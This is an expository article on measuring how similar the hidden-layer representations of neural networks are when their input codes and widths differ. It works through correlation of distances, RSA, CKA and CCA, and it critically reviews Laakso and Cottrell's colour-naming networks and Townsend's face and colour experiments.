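# Comparing the internal representations of neural networks with different input encodings and hidden-layer sizes

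## How networks with different numbers of units can be compared at all

An artificial neural network is a system of simple computing units, joined by weighted connections, that turns an input such as an image or a sentence into an output such as the name of a category. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right often enough. To find out what a network has learned, researchers look at the units between the input and the output. They may ask whether two networks trained separately arrange the same inputs in the same way. This is hard to answer when the networks receive their inputs in different formats or have different numbers of units, because the parts of one network then have no counterparts in the other. Since the late 1990s, researchers have commonly handled this by measuring how far apart each pair of inputs lies inside each network and comparing those distances between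 networks.

In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, signals run one way, layer by layer. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to get its activation. A hidden layer is a layer of units between the input and the output, and its width is the number of units in it. The input encoding is the format in which the network receives a stimulus. For instance, a colour sample can enter as a dozen real numbers or as 96 binary digits, and an experimenter can train one network on each.

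The activation vector for a stimulus lists the activation of every unit in the hidden layer when the network is presented with that stimulus. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes each neuron in the brain as an axis of a space and its activity as the coordinate on that axis, so each stimulus corresponds to a point. The same description applies directly to artificial units. A layer of 3 units gives points in three dimensions, and a layer of 1,000 units gives points in 1,000 dimensions.

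### Why the units do not pair off

If network X has two hidden units and network Y has three, their activation vectors have different lengths, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Correlating unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2 leaves Y's third unit unmatched. Padding the shorter vector with a zero would make subtraction possible, but the result would depend on the arbitrary order in which the units were listed.

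Comparing two networks unit by unit is difficult even when their hidden layers have the same width. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what a network computes, so the numbering of units is arbitrary. Two networks may also divide the same distinctions among their units differently, so that several units in one do what a single unit does in the other. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) write in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that a dimension of one network's hidden state has no counterpart in another network. Some researchers have tried to find a pairing from the data. According to Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Wang and colleagues looked in 2018 for sets of units in two networks that could each reproduce the other by linear combination, and the matching sets they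 found in the intermediate layers were very small.

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) compare networks through their responses to the same m stimuli. Within each network, they compute the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the activation vectors for every pair of stimuli. This gives an m × m distance matrix, whatever the width of the layer. The matrix is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, which leaves m(m−1)/2 distances to compare, or 3 for three stimuli and 4,950 for a hundred. They then compare the distance between stimuli 7 and 12 in one network, for example, with the distance between the same two stimuli in the other, so they don't need to know what any unit stands for.

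The correlation of distances is then the Pearson correlation between the two lists. It equals 1 when one list is an increasing linear function of the other, −1 when it is a decreasing linear function, and 0 when there is no linear relation. An older method, cluster analysis, draws a tree of the stimuli according to their closeness. Two such trees can be compared by eye, but Laakso and Cottrell knew of no accepted way to express the comparison as a number.

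### Three stimuli, worked through

Three invented networks, each shown the stimuli A, B and C, are enough to see the measure at work.

| Network | A | B | C | A to B | A to C | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (two units) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Y (three units) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 7) | (1, 9, 1) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Z (two units) | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

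Y's distances are twice X's. Subtracting each list's mean gives −1, 0, 1 for X and −2, 0, 2 for Y, so their correlation is 1. Y's extra unit and larger activations don't affect this result. For Z, the same subtraction gives 1, 0, −1, the negatives of X's values, so the correlation between Z and X is −1.

Z's points also form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the same shape and size as X's, but with the labels on different corners. The −1 therefore results from which stimulus is at which corner, not from the triangle's shape. If the shared stimuli did not pair the points in X with those in Z, the two would be indistinguishable.

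A correlation of 1 also does not guarantee that two representations have the same geometry, because Pearson correlation does not change when a constant is added to every distance. For example, distances of 13, 14 and 15 correlate perfectly with X's distances of 3, 4 and 5, but a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15 is close to equilateral, while X's triangle is right-angled.

The correlation cannot be computed for some inputs. In a one-hot code, each stimulus has its own unit, which is 1 for that stimulus and 0 for the rest, such as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair of stimuli is then √2 apart. Pearson correlation divides by the standard deviation of each list of distances. The one-hot list has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation with any other list is undefined rather than zero.

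### The other measures

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brains. A model's units have no given correspondence with the channels of a brain recording, which may be single cells or the voxels (small blocks of tissue) of a functional magnetic resonance scan. The channels recorded from two people or two species don't correspond either. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced the method of that name (RSA), which computes a matrix of dissimilarities for each system and compares the matrices. They demonstrated it by relating scans of two visual regions, the early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, to computational models of widely varying complexity. RSA built on an idea from the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, who argued in 1970 that an internal representation need not resemble its object, as long as the relations among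 representations mirror the relations among objects.

RSA is a family of methods that differ in how they measure the dissimilarity of two activation vectors and how they compare the two resulting lists of dissimilarities. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), the 2008 version used Pearson correlation across channels for the first step and Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, for the second. The correlation of distances is the RSA method that uses Euclidean distance for the first step and Pearson correlation for the second.

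Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks. Write X for the table of activations of one layer, with a row for each of n stimuli and a column for each unit, and Y for the table of the other layer. The two tables need the same number of rows but not of columns. Subtract from each column its own mean. The linear version of the score is

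CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ᵀ turns a table on its side and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The formula looks as if it were about units, since YᵀX holds one entry for every pair of units. But the numerator has a second reading. XXᵀ is an n-by-n table of dot products between stimuli, a dot product being the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖YᵀX‖² equals what one gets by multiplying XXᵀ and YYᵀ entry by entry and adding up. So linear CKA compares two tables of similarities between stimuli, much as RSA compares two tables of distances. The denominator brings the result into the range from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. Alex Williams, a neuroscientist, points out in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*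 that researchers routinely treat RSA and CKA as separate tools although the two are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as highly as possible across the stimuli. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until there are as many pairs as units in the narrower layer. The usual score is the mean of these correlations or of their squares.

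Nearest-neighbour overlap is the most local of the measures. It measures how much the k stimuli closest to a given stimulus in one network overlap with the k closest in the other, averaged over all stimuli. Studies differ in what they divide the number of shared neighbours by. If k is ten and five neighbours are shared, dividing by k gives 0.5. Klabunde and colleagues divide by the number of distinct stimuli across the two lists, which is fifteen in this example and gives 0.33.

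### What leaves each score unchanged

A measure is invariant to a change in a representation if the change leaves its score the same. Four kinds of change matter here. A translation adds the same vector to every point. A rotation turns the whole cloud of points (reflections count as rotations here). Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear map can also stretch one direction a hundredfold and shrink another, as long as it flattens none completely.

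| Measure | Translation | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RSA with correlation distance | only an equal shift of all units | no | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, Euclidean distance | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, cosine similarity | no | yes | yes | no |

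The version of RSA in the table is invariant only to translations that shift all units equally, although Klabunde and colleagues list it as invariant to translation without qualification. For example, the activation vectors (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation of 1 across units. Adding 3 to the first unit only gives (4, 2, 3) and (5, 4, 6), which have a correlation of 0.5. This changes the dissimilarity between the two vectors and can change the RSA score.

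Researchers have argued mostly about the last column. Kornblith and colleagues credit Raghu and colleagues (2017) with the argument for invariance to every invertible linear map. Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix, and the following weights by its inverse, leaves the network's output exactly the same, so the argument is that it should leave the score the same too.

Kornblith and colleagues reply with a proof that any measure with this invariance gives the same score to all full-rank representations once the layer's width reaches the number of stimuli, which makes it useless for the wide layers of modern networks. They also observe that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and that networks starting from different random weights end up with similar directions of largest variation. A measure that discards scale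 cannot distinguish networks that agree on those directions from networks that agree only on directions with little variation. The reply seems right for wide layers, where the theorem rules out such measures. For a narrow layer and a large stimulus set, the choice of measure depends on what one wants to know, because the output argument still holds.

Different measures give such different scores for X and Z that a score means very little unless its measure is named. The correlation of their distances is −1, and their linear CKA, by the formula above, is 0.53. Their nearest-neighbour overlap is 0 for k = 1, because no stimulus has the same closest neighbour in both networks. CCA gives 1, a perfect match, because three centred stimuli can vary in only two independent directions and both layers fill those two directions, so some weighted sum always fits.

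### Computable, above chance, informative

Computing a similarity score for two networks requires only that they see the same stimuli, that their responses can be matched by stimulus, and that there is some variation to compare. The layers can have different numbers of units. But a measure can return a score even when there is little structure to measure. In the one-hot code, every stimulus is equally far from every other, so the correlation of distances is undefined, yet the code has a linear CKA of 0.87 with network X. Layer size and sample size can also raise CKA in larger cases.

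The standard way to check whether a score exceeds chance is a shuffled baseline. The researcher randomly permutes the stimulus labels of one network, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe this as the common test for RSA. In the three-stimulus example, there are six ways to assign the labels A, B and C to the corners of X's triangle, and their correlations with the original are 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1, so a perfect score occurs by chance one time in six. A hundred stimuli give 4,950 distances, but these are not independent, since moving one point changes 99 of them. Shuffling whole stimuli, rather than single distances, preserves that dependence.

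Two untrained networks that receive the same pictures may easily beat a shuffled baseline, because similar pictures tend to produce similar activations even with random weights. To credit training with the agreement, one therefore also needs the score between the raw input encodings and the score between the networks before training. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA to compare speech representations with the acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. Pre-trained models had a median score of 0.90, only slightly above the 0.85 reached by spectral features with no learning in them, while randomly initialised networks reached 0.50.

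The hardest task is to infer from a score how the networks work, and even a reliable score can mislead. Klabunde and colleagues note that similar representations can lead to different outputs and that different representations can lead to the same output. X and Z illustrate the second possibility. An invertible linear map followed by a translation carries X's three points exactly onto Z's, so an output layer with adjusted weights can compute from Z whatever another output layer computes from X on these stimuli. The two networks could therefore give identical answers to every stimulus in the set even though the correlation of their distances is −1. It is no safer to infer a shared mechanism from a high score. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that such mistaken inferences could account for contradictory findings about how closely deep networks resemble primate vision.

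## Colour-naming networks with four input codes and up to ten hidden units

Laakso and Cottrell tried out the correlation of distances on small networks that name colours. They were answering the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who had argued that nobody could establish whether two networks represent their inputs in similar ways. Laakso and Cottrell wanted to know whether networks that receive the same colours in different codes arrange them alike in their hidden layers, and whether the number of hidden units matters. They compared the codes to the sensory systems of different species. *Content and cluster analysis* (Laakso and Cottrell, 2000) gave a longer account of the work two years later.

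### Four codes for the same colours

The colours came from a database of spectrophotometer readings, which record the light from a colour sample at each wavelength. Each sample had 61 readings, one every 5 nanometres from 400 to 700. Laakso and Cottrell took the 627 samples labelled red, yellow, green, blue or purple, kept 12 evenly spaced readings from each, and rescaled every reading to a whole number from 0 to 255. They then encoded the samples in four ways.

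| Code | Input units | How a sample enters the network |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Each reading becomes a number from 0 to 1, so 211 becomes 0.827 |
| Binary | 96 | Each reading becomes eight binary digits, so 211 becomes 11010011 |
| Gaussian | 60 | Each reading activates five units centred on 0, 63.75, 127.5, 191.25 and 255, most strongly those whose centres are nearest |
| Sequential | 3 | The sample's position in the list, 001 to 627, enters as three digits, so 245 becomes 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 |

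The real, binary and gaussian codes contain the same readings in different formats, while the sequential code contains only a serial number.

For each code, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks from different random starting weights. All twenty networks had three hidden units and five output units, one for each colour name. They trained each network on 523 of the samples and used the other 104 to decide when to stop, with a limit of 10,000 passes through the data. They then presented all 627 samples to each network, which gave 196,251 distances per network to compare.

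### Which hidden layers were more alike than their inputs

The real and gaussian input codes had a correlation of nearly 1, although Laakso and Cottrell had expected the input codes to correlate poorly with one another. Cluster trees of the raw real, binary and gaussian inputs looked disorganised, with greens scattered among other colours. Two such codes can still correlate highly if they scatter the colours in the same way.

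The binary code correlated with each of the other three codes at about 0.6. It distorts distances between readings because every digit counts equally. The readings 127 and 128 are neighbours, but in binary they are 01111111 and 10000000, which differ in all eight digits, while the distant readings 0 and 128 differ in only one.

| Pair of networks | Correlation of inputs | Correlation of hidden layers | Hidden layers more alike than inputs? |
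|---|---|---|---|
| Same code, different starting weights | 1 (identical inputs) | above 0.87 | No, and they could not be |
| Real and gaussian | nearly 1 | above 0.8 | No, there was almost no room |
| Real and binary | about 0.6 | above 0.8 | Yes |
| Gaussian and binary | about 0.6 | above 0.8 | Yes |
| Sequential and any other | almost 0 | somewhat lower than the rest | Yes, by the widest margin |

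So the claim that these networks are more alike in their hidden layers than in their inputs holds for the pairs that include the binary or sequential code. For real and gaussian networks, the high hidden correlation could reflect inputs that were already almost the same. Later summaries have tended to omit this distinction. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, writes that comparing the input layers did not produce high scores, which is wrong for the real and gaussian codes of 1998.

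The same-code result shows that networks with different random starting weights end up with similar hidden layers. Laakso and Cottrell gave no scores for the networks before training, so it is harder to say how much of that similarity comes from training.

### Serial numbers in colour order

The sequential pairs showed the largest gain, but they are poor evidence that networks with different input codes come to represent colour in the same way. The database listed its samples by colour, with the first 115 red, the next 120 yellow, and so on, so a sample's serial number determined its colour name. Laakso and Cottrell point out that the sequential code therefore contains some information about the category.

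A network can easily extract that information by weighting the three digits by 100, 10 and 1. The weighted sum is the sample's position in the list divided by ten, so the network only has to learn where one colour ends and the next begins. It can name every sample without any information about light. If the remaining blocks followed the order in which the paper names the colours (green, blue, purple), the numbering also placed neighbouring hues next to each other.

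The raw distances in the sequential code reflect little of this. Sample 245 is as close to 345 as it is to 244, because changing any digit by one moves the code by 0.1. Samples 459 and 460 are consecutive but lie about 0.9 apart, because the last digit drops from 9 to 0. The hundreds digit, which is the most informative about colour, accounts for only about a sixth of the average squared distance between samples. The sequential inputs can therefore determine the answer even though their distances have almost no correlation with those in the other codes. Two codes with an input correlation near zero have different patterns of distances but may still share information about the labels.

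### How labels change the distances

The networks all learned the same five names, and there is good evidence that learning names is enough to change a hidden layer's representations. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, which they call categorical perception. Once people have learned to sort things into categories, they tend to see members of the same category as more alike and members of different categories as more different.

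Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, studied the effect in networks with three hidden units. The networks had to sort twelve lines of increasing length into short, medium and long, with four lines in each category. The lines were presented in six different codes. In the plainest "place" code, which is one-hot, line 4 turns on only the fourth input unit, so all the lines are equally far apart. In the plainest "thermometer" code, line 4 turns on the first four units, so lines i and j are √|i − j| apart and lines of similar length have similar codes. The other four codes modify these two by letting activation spill over to neighbouring units or by making active units suppress their neighbours.

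Each network first learned to reproduce its input at its output, a task that involves no categories. Harnad and colleagues measured the distances between its hidden activation vectors, trained it to name the categories as well, and then measured the distances again. With all six codes, in almost every case, distances within categories shrank and distances between categories grew.

This happens because an output unit takes a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so it can separate one category from the others only with a plane through the activation space. If the points for the short lines are mixed with the rest, no such plane exists, and training has to move the points until one does. Harnad and colleagues found that the push on a point falls off exponentially with its distance from the plane, so points near a category boundary move the most. With the more arbitrary codes, learning to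 reproduce the input had already driven the points about as far apart as the hidden layer allowed, so some of them had to move closer together again to form categories.

The plain place code is the clearest case. In its inputs, line 3 is no more similar to line 4 than to line 11, so a consistent grouping by length in the hidden layer has to come from the labels. A place-coded network and a thermometer-coded network would both group the short lines together, even though the correlation between their input distances is undefined. Harnad and colleagues compared each network only with its own earlier state, so they did not measure how closely two such networks agree overall.

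They also found that the input code still matters for stimuli outside the training set. In one test they gave the networks category labels only for the lines at the ends of each category (1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 12). A network with a spread-out thermometer code then named the lines in between correctly, but a network with the plain place code did not. Laakso and Cottrell's comparison can't detect such a difference very well, since 523 of its 627 samples were training samples. Their sequential networks couldn't receive a new colour until someone chose a number for it.

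Labels have less effect when the inputs already fall into the right groups. *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues, 2018) used stimuli made of N features, each −1 or 1. In these stimuli, k features have one value throughout category A and the opposite value throughout category B, and the rest are random. The average squared distance between two stimuli is then 2(N − k) within a category and 2(N + k) between categories. With 50 features, 40 of which mark the category, these averages are 20 and 180. With only one marking feature, they are 98 and 102, and the categories almost completely overlap.

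These networks also learned first to reconstruct the stimuli and then to classify them, until they were right 99% of the time. When k was large, learning the categories hardly changed the hidden distances. As k fell, compression within categories and separation between them generally increased. At the lowest values of k, the separation weakened because the network suppressed so many irrelevant features that all the distances shrank.

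Laakso and Cottrell's colour experiments seem closer to the case where labels strongly shape the hidden layers, because the raw inputs mixed the colours together. Townsend (2023) recreated the full set of experiments with similar results. *Representation in Neural Networks* gives the correlation between inputs and hidden layers in the longer account as about 0.2, so the hidden layers were not copies of the inputs.

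### How high a score labels can produce on their own

A small calculation gives a rough idea of how much of the agreement could come from grouping by label. Suppose a network with three hidden units maps all samples of each colour to a single point, and the five points are corners of a cube with sides of length 1. Four of the points are √2 from one another, and the fifth is 1 from three of them and √3 from the fourth. If the colours are equally common, about a fifth of all pairs of samples share a colour and so have a distance of zero.

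If a second network uses the same five corners but assigns the colours to them at random, both networks group the samples in the same way, but there is no systematic match in which colours are neighbours. The correlation between their distances, averaged over all possible assignments, is still 0.87, because it depends mostly on the contrast between zero and non-zero distances and little on how the colours are arranged.

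Real hidden layers have some spread within each colour, so this idealised case is not an estimate for the 1998 networks. Even so, correlations above 0.8 between codes, or above 0.87 within one code, are about what networks could reach by grouping samples under the same five names, so they don't by themselves show that the networks all represent purple as closer to blue than to yellow.

### From one hidden unit to ten

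In their second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the hidden layer from 1 to 10 units. They used only two codes, a real code with all 61 readings and a variation on the sequential code, because the binary and gaussian codes were so similar to the real one. They also presented the samples in random order and added a test set.

Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. This was expected with one unit, because the points lie along a line and each output unit's activation can only rise or only fall along it. No output unit can therefore respond to a colour in the middle and stay off for those on both sides. Two units could do the task in principle, because a straight line can separate each of five groups of points at the corners of a pentagon from the others, but training did not find such a solution.

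The remaining networks, with 3 to 10 hidden units, gave these average correlations:

| Comparison | Real code | Sequential code |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of different widths | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Hidden layers of ten 5-unit networks with different starting weights | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| Hidden layer and input, widths 3 to 10 | 0.232 | 0.333 |
| Hidden layer and input, the ten 5-unit networks | 0.202 | 0.325 |

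The second row is a baseline for the first. Changing only the starting weights gives correlations of 0.929 and 0.944, and changing the number of hidden units gives 0.934 for both codes. Within the range tested, the number of hidden units therefore makes no noticeable difference beyond the ordinary variation between training runs. This is the most convincing result in the paper, although it covers only small networks on one task.

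Accounts of the longer paper disagree about the statistic behind such figures. Townsend describes it as Pearson's correlation, the statistic used in 1998. Shea describes a measure that ranks the pairs of samples by distance in each network and compares the two rankings. Both report high scores when comparing the hidden layers of networks with three or more hidden units.

### Real against sequential, and the claim of robustness

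The second experiment gave a very different result across codes, with real and sequential networks correlating with each other at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell regard correlations of 0.232 and 0.333 between hidden layers and inputs as low, and cite them as evidence that the hidden layers do not copy the inputs. By the same standard, the hidden layers of the real and sequential networks were not similar.

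They thought the most likely reason was shorter training. In the first experiment, a network that reached its lowest error after 2,500 passes continued to 5,000 before stopping. In the second, training could stop after 500 passes once 50 had gone by without improvement. The calculation with the cube partly supports this explanation. Two networks that both gathered the colours into tight, evenly spread groups should score well above 0.3 whatever their codes, so at least one set of networks probably had not done so. More training might have tightened the groups.

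But this explanation is a guess, because Laakso and Cottrell did not train these networks for longer to see whether the correlation rose. They had also changed the input codes, the widths and the order of presentation along with the length of training. Networks with the same code already had a correlation of 0.934 after the same short training, so if their training was incomplete, it had still given them very similar representations. Networks whose input codes have so little in common may also settle on different arrangements of the colours and keep them with further training.

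Laakso and Cottrell conclude that their measure is a robust criterion of similarity for any input encoding and any number of hidden units. This is true in the sense that the measure can be calculated in all these cases. As a claim about what the networks learn, it holds up well for different starting weights and for widths from 3 to 10. It also holds for the three codes based on the same readings, though two of those codes were nearly equivalent to begin with. It does not hold for the real and sequential codes, where the result changed between experiments. Laakso and Cottrell are more careful in their discussion than in their abstract. There they claim only that networks with different codes can come to divide up their activation spaces in similar ways, which the first experiment is enough to support.

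Shea cites work from 2000 by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task could arrive at quite different arrangements of points.

A network's training task can affect how it represents colour, even if it never learns colour names. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports colour categories in every architecture trained to recognise objects. Stable categories did not appear when a network only had to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, or when the researchers randomly shifted the hues of the training images. Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, tested networks with an odd-one-out task. A summary of that work, *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*, also describes colour categories as dependent on the task, appearing mainly in networks trained on tasks about the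 meaning or three-dimensional structure of a scene.

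## Face-recognition networks that agree overall but not on the arrangement of faces

Two networks can have a high correlation of distances simply because both group the stimuli under the same names. This seems to be almost the whole explanation for the face-recognition networks that Townsend trained for his Master of Philosophy thesis at the University of Adelaide. The university's record lists the philosophers Jon Opie and Gerard O'Brien as his supervisors. They hold that a network's hidden layer mirrors relations among the things the network has learned about, and the thesis tests that view against its rivals.

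Townsend repeated Laakso and Cottrell's colour experiments and found only small differences from the original results. He attributes these to the randomness of training and to settings that Laakso and Cottrell had left unspecified. He does not give separate figures for the repetition.

### Three scores instead of one

Townsend trained face-recognition networks on two sets of grey-scale photographs. The California set (CAFE) has 8 pictures of each of 10 people showing different emotions. The Yale set has 11 pictures of each of 15 people, which vary in expression, lighting and whether the person wears glasses. Every network had one hidden layer and one output unit per person. For each set, he trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units, to match an older face network that philosophers had discussed, and 105 narrower ones, five at every width from 5 to 25 hidden units. On average, the narrower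 networks correctly identified 97.6% of the withheld CAFE pictures and 95.0% of the withheld Yale pictures.

For CAFE, the usual correlation of distances covers 3,160 pairs of pictures. Townsend added two narrower scores. For the between-category score, he averaged the activation vectors for each person's pictures to get ten category means, then correlated the 45 distances between them. For the within-category score, he correlated the distances among pictures separately for each person, then averaged the ten correlations.

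| Average correlation between networks | CAFE, 80 units | Yale, 80 units | CAFE, 5 to 25 units | Yale, 5 to 25 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Category means | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Pictures within a category | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

(Townsend's text has 0.06 where his table has 0.08, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The narrow networks still have high scores over all pictures, only 0.11 and 0.14 below those of the wide ones, but their category means barely agree. If one narrow network places person 3 close to person 7, we can infer almost nothing about where another narrow network places them. Someone who computed only the usual score would conclude that the narrow networks represent faces in much the same way.

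The wide networks all had 80 units, but the narrow group mixed 21 widths, which complicates the comparison between them. Only 210 of the narrow group's 5,460 pairs have matching widths, so its score of 0.07 almost entirely reflects comparisons between networks of different widths. Townsend doesn't report the same-width pairs separately. However, his colour networks also mixed widths and their category means agreed closely, so mixing widths is not enough to prevent agreement.

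### How unrelated arrangements can score 0.83

Generalizing the cube calculation shows how the overall score can stay so high. Suppose that in a share p of all stimulus pairs, the two stimuli belong to the same category, and that both networks put them at distance 0. In each network, the distances for the other pairs have mean 1 and standard deviation s, and these distances are unrelated between the two networks.

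The covariance of the two lists of distances then comes only from the contrast between 0 and 1, and equals p(1 − p). The variance of each list is p(1 − p) from the same contrast, plus (1 − p)s² from the spread of the longer distances. The expected correlation is

p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p) + (1 − p)s²] = p / (p + s²)

With five equally common categories, p is about 0.2. If s is also 0.2, the correlation is 0.2 / 0.24, or 0.83, even though the networks agree only on which stimuli belong together.

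These values are only an illustration. In Townsend's sets, pairs showing the same person are rarer, about 9% of all pairs for CAFE and 6% for Yale. For the model to give his overall scores of 0.83 and 0.74, s would have to be about 0.13 and 0.15, meaning that the distances between people are fairly even. This is plausible because the hidden activations in his colour networks tended towards the corners and edges of the activation space. If a face network with 15 hidden units did the same and put each person at a randomly chosen corner, the spread would be about 0.13 of the mean distance. In a real network, pictures of the same person don't coincide, which weakens the contrast, so the spread would have to be smaller still. It may well have been smaller, since a different formula, based on how much corresponding distances differ in length, gave 0.94 and 0.93 for the same category means.

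The usual baseline, which shuffles individual pictures, would not expose the problem. It breaks up the groups, so almost any two networks that had learned the task would beat it. A stricter baseline would keep each person's pictures together and shuffle the people instead. In the model, a score of 0.83 would be no better than this stricter baseline.

### Colour networks with a stable arrangement

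Townsend's colour networks gave a very different result. They classified samples from the Munsell system, which describes each colour by its hue, lightness and saturation as people judge them. He used two sets of samples. One was Laakso and Cottrell's, with all 61 readings per sample. The other had 1,269 samples with 421 readings each and added five intermediate hues to the original five. On each set, he trained separate groups of networks to name the hue, the lightness (eight levels) or the saturation (seven levels). Most hidden layers had 5 to 25 units, but some hue and lightness networks had as few as two, the size at which Laakso and Cottrell's networks had failed.

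In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the smaller set and the second for the larger.

| Average correlation | Hue | Lightness | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and hidden layer, all samples | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.76, 0.69 | 0.44, 0.45 |
| Input and hidden layer, category means | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.88, 0.80 |
| Two hidden layers, all samples | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.81, 0.78 |
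| Two hidden layers, category means | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Two hidden layers, within a category | 0.66, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.48 | 0.81, 0.77 |
| Hidden layer and Munsell arrangement, category means | 0.89, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.94, 0.97 |

For hue, the category means of different networks correlate at 0.92 and 0.97. Townsend's networks therefore place the same colours near each other, even though their training labels contained only names. The 1998 scores had not settled whether they did.

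Networks trained on different inputs also agreed. Townsend compared networks trained on the smaller set with those trained on the larger one, using the 627 samples that the sets share. The category means correlated at 0.90 for hue and 0.97 for both lightness and saturation. This is a milder test than a switch from real numbers to binary digits, because 421 readings record much the same spectrum as 61, only more finely. However, the hue networks had also learned different numbers of categories, five in one group and ten in the other.

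Networks with the same inputs but different tasks were much less alike. Hue and lightness networks correlated at only 0.17 on the smaller set and 0.07 on the larger, and the highest correlation between any two tasks was 0.57. Townsend reasonably takes this as evidence that the task shapes the hidden layer. But the low scores are partly to be expected from the model above. A lightness network groups a dark red with a dark blue, while a hue network separates them, so the short distances fall on different pairs.

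To compare the networks with human colour relations, Townsend followed the Munsell system, placing the hues at equal intervals around a circle and the levels of lightness and saturation along lines. He then correlated the distances between these points with the distances between category means. The test is coarse with five hues because the circle has only two different distances to match, one between neighbours and one between non-neighbours. The correlation of 0.89 therefore mainly shows that neighbouring hues were closer together. The correlation of 0.97 for ten hues is more convincing because a circle of ten has five different distances.

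For hue, the overall correlation between input and hidden layer is low, at 0.30 and 0.20, which suggests a thorough reorganisation. For category means, it is 0.76 and 0.81, so the average spectra of the hues were already arranged roughly as they are in the hidden layers. Townsend doesn't report how well the average spectra alone match the colour circle, and without that figure it is hard to tell how much of this arrangement the networks learned and how much came from the stimuli.

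### Why hues and not people

Townsend leaves open why the narrow face networks had no common arrangement. He suggests that they may have been too small to encode relations the task did not require, or that the task only required separating the people. Size alone can't explain it, because colour networks of the same widths did develop a common arrangement. More likely, the people lacked the strong arrangement that the hues had.

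Hues form a continuous series. Some samples called yellow are almost green, and their spectra are close to those of samples called green. A network with a few smooth hidden units tends to give similar inputs similar activations, so yellow and green end up next to each other unless training forces them apart. There is no comparable series of pictures leading from one person to another. Also, a CAFE picture has 91,200 pixels and the set has only 80 pictures, so some weighted sum of the pixels can generally give each picture any chosen value. Training could therefore put the ten people almost anywhere in the hidden layer, depending on the random starting weights.

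Work on larger classifiers supports the idea that training on names favours even spacing. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes how, late in training, category means measured from their common centre approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another, so the distances between them also approach equality. Close to that state, a correlation between two networks' category means depends on the small differences that remain, which may be accidental. Townsend did not test whether his face networks were approaching this state.

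Names can also lead to a circle if the task itself is circular. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) studied networks that add whole numbers modulo 97, so that 96 + 1 gives 0. Spacing the 97 possible answers equally would take 96 dimensions, but the networks arranged both the numbers and the answers in circles in two dimensions. In their mathematical analysis, equal spacing reduces the classification error term by no more than a fixed amount, whereas a circle reduces the penalty on large weights by an amount that grows with the number of categories. The inputs were one-hot, so the circle could not have come from distances among them. Townsend's hues are only a loose analogy, because their arrangement could have come from the spectra.

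The category means of the 80-unit face networks correlated at 0.81 and 0.82, possibly because these networks kept more of the layout of the pictures. Before training, each hidden unit computes a random weighted sum of pixels. Distances across 80 such sums follow the distances between the pictures fairly closely, while distances across five or ten can be badly distorted. If training then moved the points only a little, wide networks would share an arrangement that none of them had learned. The within-category scores fit this account, since training on labels does not require two networks to arrange pictures of the same person in the same way. These scores are also higher for Yale, where changes of lighting alter large parts of every face in the same way. A correlation between the pixels and the 80-unit hidden layers would help to check this explanation, but Townsend does not report one.

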